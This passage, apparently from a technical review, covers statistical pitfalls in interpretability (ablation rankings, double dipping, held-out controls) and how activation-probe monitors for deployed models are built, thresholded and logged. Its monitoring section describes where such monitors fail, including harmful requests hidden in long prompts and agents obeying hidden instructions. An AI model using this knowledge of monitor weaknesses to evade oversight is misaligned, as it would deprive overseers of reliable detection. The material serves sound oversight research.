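| Neurons, integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

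The same heads and MLP blocks consistently rank high within a task, but ablating another task's circuit harms performance on that task about as much as ablating its own. A component can therefore rank high on addition prompts because the model relies on it for almost everything. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads was an attention sink, and the other two attended to the relevant tokens whatever the task.

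Li and Subramani point out that this sharing may be how the model works rather than a failure of the method. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* describes a counterpart in the brain, where areas of the frontal and parietal lobes respond during many different demanding tasks.

The smallest gap, 0.7 points, may partly reflect how much of the model the ablation removed. With integrated gradients, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, and a model without them is unlikely to do any task. If both ablations bring accuracy close to zero, the gap has to be small. So the result is good evidence that these rankings fail to isolate mechanisms specific to a task, but weaker evidence that no such mechanisms exist.

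Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belong to one task's circuit but not to another's. This usually hurt performance on other tasks at least as much as on the circuit's own task. Addition was the exception, since ablating its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 per cent on addition and by 25 per cent on the other tasks.

Their control is a version of the random sample described above. They ablated randomly chosen components from outside the circuit, matching the circuit's components in number and kind but not necessarily in layer. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy more than the control did, and the difference averaged 56 per cent of normal accuracy for circuits found with integrated gradients but only 11 per cent for those found with relevance patching. The small difference for relevance patching suggests that it left out components about as important to the model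 as many of those it selected. The 56 per cent figure is probably too high, because the addition circuit in Llama leaves no MLP blocks for the control to ablate.

The two scoring methods also selected different components, and changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while integrated gradients' circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. If the circuits in each pair are equal in size, they share about 37 and 72 per cent of their components, respectively.

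Neuron circuits are much more specific, but with 3.9 per cent reuse, nearly all the top neurons for a typical prompt are missing from the task's circuit. Ablating the neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the names task.

Requiring features to be consistent across prompts can exclude those that matter on a particular prompt, as a test with learned features in Gemma-2-2B shows. Ablating the 256 features common to most prompts in the names task left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own top 10 per cent of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, because each prompt's own set was larger, with roughly 1,000 to 3,000 features. Ablating equally large random sets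 of active features would show how much of the damage comes from the number of features alone.

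## Choosing and testing components on the same data

A ranking can be circular for purely statistical reasons, even when the metric and inputs suit the question. Every measured effect is partly real and partly noise from the particular prompts in the sample. Ranking components by measured effect favours those whose noise happened to be positive, and testing the top-ranked components on the same prompts counts that noise again.

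### 144 heads that do nothing

Suppose that none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads affects a task, and that a researcher measures each head's ablation effect with a standard error of 0.05 nats. Most measurements will fall between −0.1 and 0.1. But the largest of 144 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.6 standard errors above the mean, so the top head will seem to have an effect of about 0.13 nats. Its ordinary 95 per cent interval runs from 0.03 to 0.23, which excludes zero. There is a 97 per cent chance that at least one of the 144 intervals will lie entirely above zero.

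The top head's expected effect on new prompts is zero. Measuring the head again on the same prompts seems to confirm the original result, but only because ablation with a fixed replacement value involves no randomness and so gives exactly 0.13 again.

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove an upper limit on this bias. If a researcher averages the k largest of m estimates, none of which reflects a real effect, then

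bias ≤ σ · √(2 · ln(m/k))

where σ is the standard error of each estimate. The limit is 0.16 nats for the top head and 0.13 for the top five, while the expected values in this example are about 0.13 and 0.11. The bias shrinks if one component is far ahead of the rest, because noise then rarely changes the winner. It disappears if the researcher chooses components on one dataset and measures them on an independent one.

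Having another team repeat the study may not expose the problem. *The Random Analyst* (Biau, 2026) analyses what happens when several teams each collect new data and report the largest estimate. In the example above, each team would report an effect of about 0.13 nats, give or take 0.02. Their results would agree more closely than if they had all measured a head chosen in advance, where the spread would be 0.05. Yet two teams would pick the same head only once in 144 attempts. A replication should therefore check which heads have the largest estimated effects, as well as how large those effects are.

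### Double dipping in neuroscience

Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it as selecting something and analysing the selection with the same data, when the result isn't independent of the selection rule. They found such an analysis in at least 57 of the 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The researchers don't conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may have been small or affected only a side result.

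One of their examples shows that splitting the data after selection doesn't help. They scanned people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Using all the data, they selected the points in a visual region that responded differently to any two conditions. They then divided the data, trained a classifier on one half and tested it on the other. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90 per cent accuracy, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. When they kept the test data out of the selection, accuracy on random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, it fell to chance for the task and to about 75 per cent for the kind of object. A researcher makes the same mistake by selecting neurons using every prompt, then training a probe on half the prompts and testing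 it on the rest.

Double dipping can also distort results for a region that really is active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected points by the difference between A and D, then compared A with B on the same data. The difference between A and B was significant in 20 of 100 simulations, instead of the expected 5 or so. The equivalent for attention heads would be to choose heads for their effect on copying, then use the same prompts to argue that they matter more for copying than for arithmetic.

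### Held-out prompts and stronger tests

The basic remedy is to rank components on one set of prompts, fix the selection, and measure its effect on a held-out set. This removes the bias caused by sampling noise. Eftekharizadeh (2026) gives a small example from Llama-3.2-1B in *What Would Falsify It?*. An intervention on the model's activations had an estimated effect of 0.0018 when measured on the data used to settle the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test data, the estimate was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

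Held-out prompts should differ from the selection prompts by more than random sampling. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses separate sets of prompts for choosing heads, computing the replacement values and measuring the final effect, so that the test doesn't reuse the same names or sentence templates. Biau notes that a held-out set loses its value if researchers keep changing which components they select based on the held-out results.

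Matched controls are a stronger test because they show whether an effect is unusual, not just whether it is real. If removing almost any head from layer 0 does damage, a held-out effect for one head is little evidence that this head matters more than the others. The researcher therefore applies the same ablation to random sets of components matched in number, kind and layer. One random set isn't enough. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) points out that most heads can be removed without measurable loss, so a single unmatched control will usually look harmless. The paper also describes a genomics study by Kendiukhov in which ablating the top-ranked heads did no damage, while ablating twenty random ones did.

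*ObserverBench* (2026) matches its controls more closely. The researchers ranked 784 heads by how strongly they attend to the relevant token, ablated the top 32 on separate prompts, and kept eight. They then used 256 new prompts to compare those eight with heads from the same layers that had similar output norms and attention patterns. Ablating the selected heads did much more damage. But the controls rarely copy earlier text, so ablating them probably did less damage than ablating random heads would have.

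Another control is to run the whole selection procedure on an untrained copy of the model, which would show how much of a result comes from the procedure. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its title refers to a similar problem in neuroscience. Researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people, and standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions.

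The researcher can then test the selected components with a different intervention. The damage from ablation can depend on the replacement value, and repeating the same intervention on new prompts would reproduce any such artefact. *ObserverBench* selected heads by mean ablation and found that zero-ablating them also damaged the model more than zero-ablating the controls.

The most demanding of these tests uses a different task. Even if a head passes the other tests, the model may need it for nearly everything, as with the components that Li and Subramani found in all six of their circuits. To claim that a head matters for copying in particular, a researcher has to show that removing it hurts performance less on other tasks.

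### Correcting for the selection

If new prompts aren't available, selective inference can correct the statistics for the selection. Neufeld, Perry and Witten review such methods in *Inference conditional on selection* (2026). When they simulated many candidates with no real effects, an ordinary 90 per cent interval for the largest estimate contained the true value less than 1 per cent of the time. When the real effects were strong, the interval contained the true value 89 per cent of the time, because the candidate with the largest real effect nearly always had the largest estimate.

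The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, widens every confidence interval to account for the number of candidates. With 144 heads and a standard error of 0.05 nats, the 95 per cent interval widens from ±0.10 to ±0.18 nats around the estimate, so an effect of 0.13 nats is no longer significant.

This correction is reliable on average over all possible winners, but less so when the wrong candidate wins. Neufeld and colleagues simulated one candidate with a real effect and many with none. The corrected 90 per cent intervals contained the winner's true value 98 per cent of the time overall, but only 81 per cent of the time when a candidate with no effect won. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer methods that account for which candidate won.

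For the 144 heads, the calculation works like this:

1. Suppose the top head scores 0.13 and the runner-up 0.11. The top head could only have won by scoring above 0.11.
2. A head with no effect has a 1.39 per cent chance of scoring above 0.11 and a 0.47 per cent chance of scoring above 0.13.
3. Given that it won, its chance of scoring above 0.13 is therefore 0.47/1.39, or about 34 per cent.

The p-value is 0.34 instead of 0.0047, so the result is not statistically significant. This simple version of the method assumes that the errors for different heads are independent. They are usually correlated when the ablation effects are measured on the same prompts, so a real analysis would have to account for the correlations. The method also has little power when the top two scores are close, even if both effects are real.

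Testing on half the prompts raises the standard error from 0.05 to 0.071, but a researcher who picks five heads on one half and tests them on the other has to correct for only five tests. They can detect effects above 0.18 nats, the same threshold as when testing all 144 heads on the full dataset, and their estimates are unbiased. Language-model researchers can also often generate more prompts, whereas neuroscientists have to pay for every scan, so held-out data will usually be the better choice.

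### Checking results while a test is running

Researchers can also mislead themselves by using the results to decide when to stop collecting data. Suppose someone tests one head on 100 prompts and adds another 100 whenever the result isn't significant. If the head has no effect, a test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false positive when they check once. If they check after every 100 prompts, up to ten times, the chance rises to about 19 per cent.

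*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts anytime-valid methods to interventions on neural networks. The main tool of these methods is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with at least a 95 per cent chance of all containing the true average. The researcher can therefore check the interval after every prompt and stop once the answer is clear.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the 5 per cent chance of error among all possible looks. After n prompts, the method spends δₙ = 6 · 0.05/(π²n²). These amounts add up to 0.05 even if the test never ends. If each prompt gives a score between 0 and 1, the interval is the average plus or minus

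√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) )

After 1,000 prompts, this is 0.095. It would be 0.043 if we checked the results only once, so being able to stop at any time more than doubles the interval's width.

A more efficient method tests each possible average m with a gambling game. The researcher starts with 1 unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. A bet of size λ multiplies the money by 1 + λ · (score − m). If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of the money ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The researcher therefore rules out every m for which the money reaches 20 units. For example, if every score is 0.9, betting 0.5 that each score will be above m = 0.5 multiplies the money by 1.2 each time and rules out that value after 17 prompts. In Asiaee's experiments, betting reduced the number of tests required by a factor of 10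 to 30.

Asiaee also allows the researcher to concentrate on suspected failures. Suppose one kind of test makes up 1 per cent of the intended distribution, but the researcher draws half of all tests from that kind alone and the rest from the intended distribution. That kind then makes up 50.5 per cent of the tests. Weighting its results by 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02, and the others by 2 restores the intended average.

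These methods require scores with known upper and lower bounds. A change in log-probability has no such bounds, so the researcher has to cap or rescale it, which changes the quantity being estimated. The methods correct for checking one head's results repeatedly, but picking the best of 144 heads requires a separate correction or held-out data.

### Huang's tests of head ablation in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, combined several of these checks. The model's task was to copy a word from a repeated list, for example to complete "river chair stone apple. river chair stone" with "apple". Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn and measured how much the log-probability of the right word dropped. Huang then selected the five heads with the largest drops on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others.

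Before this test, Huang found a mistake in existing code for ablating heads. An attention module places its heads' outputs side by side, then multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice of the result, where each number can contain contributions from every head.

Suppose two heads output u = 2 and v = 1, and the matrix turns these into (u + v, u − v) = (3, 1). Removing the head that outputs u should give (1, −1). Zeroing the first number in the matrix's output instead gives (0, 1), which still contains part of u and has lost part of v.

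The faulty scores correlated at 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two rankings shared none of their top five heads. Two unrelated rankings of 144 heads would also share none 84 per cent of the time, so the faulty ranking was about as informative as a random one. Held-out prompts would probably not have revealed this, because the code would have removed the same wrong numbers on every prompt. Huang solved this with an automatic check that the ablation zeroes exactly one head's slice before the mixing and leaves the rest unchanged.

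Huang also examined the choice of metric. GPT-2 small got 99.5 per cent of the copying prompts right and none of a set of simple additions. No ablation could lower its accuracy on addition, which was already zero. An answer still counts as correct if the probability of the right word falls from 90 to 60 per cent, so accuracy near 100 per cent may not reflect a large loss of confidence. Huang used log-probability to select and test the heads because it reflects changes in both cases.

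The next table gives the results with the correct ablation, along with those for DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with 72 heads. Each effect is the average drop in log-probability, in nats, from removing one head.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the two halves of the prompts | 0.974 | 0.957 |
| Held-out effect of the five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
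| Effect of random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| Effect of random heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Selected heads' effect on copying minus their effect on addition | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| p-value for that difference, compared with random heads | 0.078 | 0.001 |

For GPT-2, an effect of 0.412 nats lowers the typical probability of the right word from about 44 to 29 per cent. Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads for each control, and none matched the effect of the selected heads. These controls needed no extra runs, because Huang had already measured every head. The fully random sets could include the selected heads, which account for about half of the 0.029 average. The gap between the selected heads and the others is therefore slightly larger than the table shows.

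The ranking of GPT-2's heads was almost the same on both halves of the prompts, so sampling noise was not the main problem. This also made the selected heads almost certain to beat randomly chosen ones on the held-out half. But both halves used the same sentence pattern and pool of words, so the ranking might be less stable on other kinds of copying.

The main problem was that removing the selected heads damaged the model more generally. Removing one also lowered the log-probability of the right sum by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of its effect on copying, which leaves the difference of 0.139 in the table. GPT-2 small can't do these additions at all, so the heads must affect something more general than copying. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where they could influence nearly everything that follows. In the one larger run Huang had planned, with 500 prompts per task, the difference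 between the tasks fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

The heads may still have a special role in copying. A drop of one nat may not mean the same thing on a task the model almost always gets right as on one it always gets wrong, and Huang tried only one comparison task. In DistilGPT2, removing the selected heads hurt copying much more than addition. Huang also used only zero ablation. Because the heads were removed one at a time, the results don't show whether they can replace each other. For GPT-2, the results still show that removing these heads hurts copying more than removing random heads does.

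Huang's main analysis took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor, so the computation required is a weak reason to skip such checks on small models.

### A matched set and a power gate

Eftekharizadeh proposes a rule for deciding whether a measurement is good enough to support any conclusion about selected components. The rule comes from a study of whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the information that caused the answer. The prompt contains a multiple-choice question and a sentence saying that an expert chose a particular wrong option. That sentence raises the rate at which the three main models choose the option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but their explanations seldom mention the expert. If the explanations depend on this hint internally, some components may carry the hint's effect.

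Eftekharizadeh ranks the components, then divides the share of the hint's effect that the top ones reproduce by the share that a random set of the same kinds of components from the same layers reproduces. A ratio well above 1 suggests that a few components produce most of the effect. A ratio near 1 may mean that the effect is spread over many components, or that the measurement is too noisy to locate it.

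The power gate is meant to exclude noisy measurements. On a separate set of prompts, it requires that

effect / spread of the effect ≥ 2

effect of top components / effect of matched random components ≥ 2

Eftekharizadeh fixed both thresholds before running the test. The top 24 components had initially done 2.42 times as well as the matched set. On the separate prompts, that ratio was 1.85 and the effect was only 0.57 times its spread, so the result met neither threshold. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the experiment didn't establish a role for these components, though they may still have one.

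The ratio can also depend heavily on the metric. In an earlier experiment on how the model produces its answer, the top 24 of 476 components reproduced 91 per cent of the hint's effect, 2.85 times as much as a matched set did. When Eftekharizadeh scored the whole sequence of tokens instead of one position, the ratio fell to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104 per cent of the effect.

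Matching by layer and kind doesn't control for general importance. Under Eftekharizadeh's own standard, the control components should matter about as much as the chosen ones for producing text in general, but the reported test didn't match them in this way. A good next step for Huang's work would also be to compare the heads with others whose removal does similar damage on ordinary text, and see whether removing Huang's heads still harms copying more.

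Another control repeats the selection procedure with scrambled labels. Eftekharizadeh looked for directions in the model's activations that encode which option the expert chose. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing such a direction had a clear effect, larger than that of removing random directions with realistic statistical properties. But removing a direction found by the same method from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. A researcher could apply this control to heads by scrambling the right answers, selecting the top heads again and testing them on the real task.

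### What the component computes

Suppose a head passes all of these tests. Its effect persists on new prompts, exceeds that of equally important heads in the same layer, appears under several interventions and is limited to copying. Removing the head could do the same damage whether it finds the earlier occurrence of the current word, carries the identity of the word that followed that occurrence, or only signals that the text is repeating.

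Evidence from several methods can leave the same uncertainty. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) studied heads that the model needed for a task. A probe could read relevant information from the heads' activations, and restoring the heads repaired the model's answer on the same prompt. But moving their activations to a different prompt didn't cleanly transfer the computation. To find out what a head computes, a researcher needs a hypothesis specific enough to predict the model's new answer when the head's activation changes.

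## Deciding what to log and monitor

A company that runs a language model has to decide which signals to record long before anyone has a hypothesis about what most of its components do. The best choice depends on what the record is for. A component that is very important to how the model works may be nearly useless for monitoring.

### Alarms, investigations and research

A live alarm scores a conversation while the model is working, early enough for someone to block a response or stop an action. It usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The activations must contain enough information for the probe to distinguish dangerous conversations from ordinary ones, but the model doesn't have to use that information.

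An investigation looks for the cause of a known incident, so a component's effect on the model's output matters. But the relevant effect is the one in the conversation where the incident occurred, and a ranking averaged over ordinary text can miss components that matter only on rare inputs.

Data stored for research has to help answer questions that nobody has asked yet. Researchers can wait days for an answer, so a broad record is more useful to them than one that is available quickly.

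Investigators and researchers also need some way to decide where to look, and one option is to find activations that depart from normal. A simple measure is

z = (activation − its usual mean) / its usual standard deviation

If an activation is usually about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, then a value of 0.8 has a z-score of 12. The largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averages 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so even a value as large as 2,700 is not unusual for it, with a z-score of only 1.

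A model with 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers has 655,360 stream entries per token, and storing a mean and standard deviation for each would take only about 5 MB. But with this many entries, a threshold of three standard deviations would flag about 1,800 of them on an average token, if they were normally distributed. A useful threshold would have to be much higher, and even then an unusual activation might only mean that someone wrote in a rare language.

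### Information the model doesn't use

In a hypothetical model that receives harmful and harmless requests equally often, component R outputs 3 for a harmful request and −3 for a harmless one, but the later layers multiply its output by zero. Component K outputs 1 on every request, and the model writes nonsense if K is removed.

| Component | Accuracy of a probe for harmful requests | Effect of zeroing the component |
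|---|---|---|
| R | 100% | none |
| K | 50% (chance) | very large |

A live alarm should read R, but an ablation ranking would put K first and R last.

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, makes the general point that information a probe can recover from a model need not affect what the model does. One way to check is amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021. The researcher removes a property from the activations and looks for a change in the model's behaviour. If a probe finds the property along a direction w, for instance, a simple way to remove it from an activation h is

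h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) · w

With h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). If the probe now fails but the model's answers stay the same, the model probably wasn't using the information in that direction. It could still be using a copy in another direction. A change in the answers is also ambiguous, because w may carry other information that the model needs.

Importance for one purpose can also be a poor guide to importance for another. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues found that causal localisation, which identifies the layers with the most effect on a model's recall of a fact, didn't predict the best layer to edit to change that fact. The toy network shows how this can happen. On its first input, removing D lowers the output the most. But D is already above its cap, so increasing it can't raise the output from 4 to 5. That would require raising B from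 3 to 4. Editing is a different task from monitoring, so the paper's result is only indirect evidence about where a monitor should read.

A readable signal may also measure something other than what its label suggests. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, studied directions in activations that are supposed to show whether a model's answer is correct. Models endorse most correct answers when asked to check them, so Lu looked at cases where correctness and endorsement conflict. A real correctness signal would rank correct answers that the model rejects above wrong answers that it endorses. Lu computed a direction from the difference between the average activations for correct and wrong answers, then tested it on a different subject. It favoured the wrong answers in all eight comparisons, across four models and two subjects (mathematics and films).

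Lu tested only cases where the model was confident in its judgement, so the result doesn't show how often such conflicts arise in normal use. But an alarm based on this direction would tend to miss confident mistakes, which are probably the ones an operator most wants to catch.

A probe can also succeed without detecting what it was built to detect. Sion's own experiments tested whether a probe could identify a path that a language model had considered but not chosen. In one design, a probe that identified the chosen path could work out the other by elimination, so success would not have shown whether the model represented the alternative. In a version that blocked this shortcut, accuracy was 52.1 per cent, which is not distinguishable from chance. Anyone who builds an alarm can run a similar check by comparing the probe with a classifier that is given only the text.

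### How published monitors choose where to read

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to detect conversations that could lead to serious harm. They chose which layer to probe by five-fold cross-validation, which means splitting the training data into five parts and, for each part, training a probe on the other four and testing it on that one. They chose layer 31 of 80. In a later run, layer 30 did slightly better, which is unsurprising because the residual stream at layer 31 is the stream at layer 30 plus the output of one more layer.

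*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used the same procedure for probes that predict whether a model will solve a problem before it starts writing. It also used this procedure to choose the token position from the last few tokens of the prompt.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that informed the probes Google now runs on its Gemini models. The paper's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks by reading a single layer halfway through the model. The paper reports no procedure for choosing that layer.

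In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. For the two agent tests, Gao fixed layer 14 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model before setting any thresholds. The main text doesn't explain this choice.

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) avoid choosing which layers to monitor by joining the activations from every layer into one long vector. They then measure the angles between this vector and the corresponding vectors for a few hundred reference examples, and train a probe on those angles.

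| Monitor | Where it reads | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | Layer 31 of 80 | Cross-validated accuracy |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Best layer and token position for each probe | Cross-validation |
| Kramár and colleagues | Halfway through the model | Fixed, no procedure reported |
| Gao, agent tests | Layer 14 | Fixed in advance, no reason in the main text |
| Bakker and Louizos | All layers together | No single layer to choose |

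None of the five papers describes using activation size, gradients or ablation effects to decide where to read. This makes sense for a live alarm, because cross-validation directly measures how well a probe can read the property at each layer. But cross-validation needs labelled examples of what the alarm should detect. McKenzie and colleagues note that developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor and may overlook some that matter.

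Pooling all the layers saves storage and lets a probe trained on one model work on others. The angles to 300 reference examples take 600 bytes at 16 bits each, compared with 1.3 MB for the full activations of an 80-layer model at one token. On average, a probe transferred to another model kept at least 85 per cent of the original probe's advantage over chance, though transfer was much weaker for some tasks. Pooling also gives more weight to layers with larger vectors, even when the layers aren't explicitly ranked by size. If one layer's vectors have a norm of 1 and another's have a norm of 10, the second layer gets 100 times as much weight in the cosine of the angle.

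How a probe combines tokens can matter more than a small change of layer. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in long prompts, most of them hundreds of thousands of tokens long. An attention probe, which takes a weighted average over all tokens, missed 88 per cent of the requests. Another probe at the same layer, which took weighted averages within ten-token windows and used the highest, missed 3 per cent and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of harmless long prompts.

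A log that keeps only each conversation's average activation would lose a signal confined to a few tokens in a long prompt, whichever layer it came from. If ten tokens in a prompt of 900,000 score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.00006, while the highest ten-token average is 5.

### Keeping false alarms within a limit

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. But an operator has to pick one threshold and accept the false alarms it produces.

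The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had an average AUROC above 0.91, but caught only 43 per cent of high-stakes conversations when it raised false alarms on 1 per cent of the others. The best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55 per cent. If one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, the probe would raise 430 correct alarms and almost 10,000 false ones in a million conversations. That may be acceptable if each alarm only triggers a closer check by a larger model, which is how McKenzie and colleagues suggest using the probe.

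Gao examined this problem in four settings. In each, Gao set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5 or 10 per cent, then measured how they performed on test data. The table gives the results for monitors that used only activations.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarms, 5% limit | Cases caught, 5% limit | False alarms, 10% limit | Cases caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
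| High-stakes conversations | 0.94 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| Refusals by the model | 0.93 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| An agent obeying hidden instructions | 0.80 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| An agent failing at a browser task | 0.87 | no threshold | – | no threshold | – |

The limits held in the first two settings, though the monitors missed many cases. In the third, which used a set of tests called AgentDojo, the 10 per cent threshold produced nearly twice as many false alarms as intended. A monitor that relied on text and one that combined text with activations each had a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, so the activations weren't the cause.

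Gao had set the AgentDojo threshold on 100 harmless cases, which should have kept the false-alarm rate below about 9 per cent, but 14 of the 75 harmless test cases triggered false alarms. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of seeing that many would have been only about 0.2 per cent, so the test tasks probably differed in some way. Another version of the monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the 5 per cent threshold.

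Gao's browser test had only 23 harmless tasks, too few to set a reliable threshold. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks, the chance that more than 5 per cent of future harmless tasks will exceed it is 0.95^m. That chance falls below 5 per cent only when m is at least 59. If the operator can accept up to 10 per cent of future harmless tasks exceeding the threshold, the same confidence requires 29 tasks.

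These have to be separate tasks, because one task can give a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each chance has probability p and they are independent, then

chance of at least one false alarm in n chances = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.05 and n = 10, this is 40 per cent. The AgentDojo figures in the table already account for it because each case had ten attempts and Gao counted an alarm on any harmless attempt.

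An operator who saves only the conversations that triggered an alarm will have the false alarms but none of the harmless conversations that scored below the threshold. False alarms alone don't show how ordinary tasks usually score, so it will be hard to reset the threshold when the model's users or tasks change. The log also needs a random sample of ordinary tasks, with each score labeled by task.

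### The cost of storing activations

Copying activations while the model runs takes little time or memory. When Gao captured one layer of the Qwen model, the delay was too small to detect with one input at a time and 0.067 per cent with batches of eight. The copied activations took up 4 to 41 MiB of memory, depending on the length of the input. These figures don't include running a probe or writing anything to disk.

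Storage is the main limit on how much to log. The table gives the storage needed for a model the size of Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers and a stream of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number.

| What to store | Size |
|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 16 KB |
| All 80 layers, one token | 1.3 MB |
| One layer, a million conversations of 1,000 tokens | 16 TB |
| All 80 layers, a million conversations of 1,000 tokens | 1.3 PB (1,300 TB) |

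The speed of writing to storage may also limit how much can be logged. Hardware that processes 10,000 tokens a second would produce 164 MB of activations per second for one layer and 13 GB per second for all layers.

Residual streams don't include attention weights, which take even more space to store. In a conversation of 1,000 tokens, each head has about 500,000 weights, because each token can attend to itself and every earlier token. With 64 heads in each of the 80 layers, the weights for one conversation take up about 5.1 GB, compared with 1.3 GB for all the residual streams.

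Researchers can greatly reduce storage by limiting which tokens they log instead of which layers. Lu saved activations at the last token of each answer and did all the later analysis offline. The largest set had 2,775 questions with two answers each. Even for the 80-layer model in the table, saving every layer at one token per answer for that set would take only 7.3 GB. This works well when the researcher knows which token matters, but an investigator may not know that after an incident that unfolded over a long conversation.

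Probe developers can either store activations or recompute them. Kramár and colleagues recommend saving them to disk if the probe reads only one layer, because this makes trying new designs much faster. They report that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), whose probes read many layers, recommend regenerating activations during training instead. Very long prompts make storage harder even for one layer. In the example above, a million-token prompt would take 16 GB. Kramár and colleagues couldn't fit their long-prompt activations in their processors' memory, and training on them cost 22 times as much as training on short prompts.

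### Recomputing activations later

An operator can avoid most of this storage by keeping the tokens, the weights and the settings, then running the conversation through the model again when someone needs its activations. A million conversations of 1,000 tokens take about 4 GB at 4 bytes per token. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB, and the operator needs only one copy of each version. Storing 52 versions in a year would take 7.3 TB, less than half the space needed for one layer's activations.

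This works because the input and the weights determine the activations. Gao uses the same fact to set a limit on what activation monitors can add:

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here Y is the outcome to predict, A is the activations and O is everything the model received. The formula means that someone who has O can learn nothing more about Y from A. A probe may still outperform a practical text classifier, because the activations already reflect much of the processing needed to interpret the text. But an operator who keeps O loses no evidence about Y by deleting the activations.

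Recomputation takes moderate computing time. McKenzie and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of two operations per parameter per token, which gives 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token conversation in a 70-billion-parameter model. Hardware that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about a third of a second. At that rate, recomputing 1,000 conversations would take about six minutes, and recomputing all one million would take about four days.

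Exact replay, which reproduces every number, requires more than a transcript. The operator has to keep:

- the token sequence itself, including hidden instructions, formatting tokens, results from tools and the model's own output, because the same text can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way
- any images, audio or other files that the model received
- the exact weights, including any small updates loaded on top of them and any compression
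- the number format, the rules for shortening long conversations, and any changes that the system made to activations during the run
- the same version of the software and the same type of hardware
- a record of how the system grouped requests, or software whose results don't depend on the grouping

Nobody needs the random seed that the model used to choose its words, because the saved tokens already record the choices.

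The last two items matter because computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Different hardware, or a different number of requests in a batch, can change that order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 therefore gives 256 after rounding, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. But adding the two 1s first and then adding 256 gives 258. Software usually adds in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

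Small differences of this kind probably don't matter for most research, but they can matter when auditing a live alarm. If the threshold is 0.500 and the live score was 0.501, a replay might give 0.499, making it look as if the alarm never went off. The operator should save the score and decision at the time, which takes only a few bytes. It is also worth saving the full live activations for a small random sample of conversations and comparing them with a replay. A large mismatch would mean the record is missing something, such as a software update that nobody logged.

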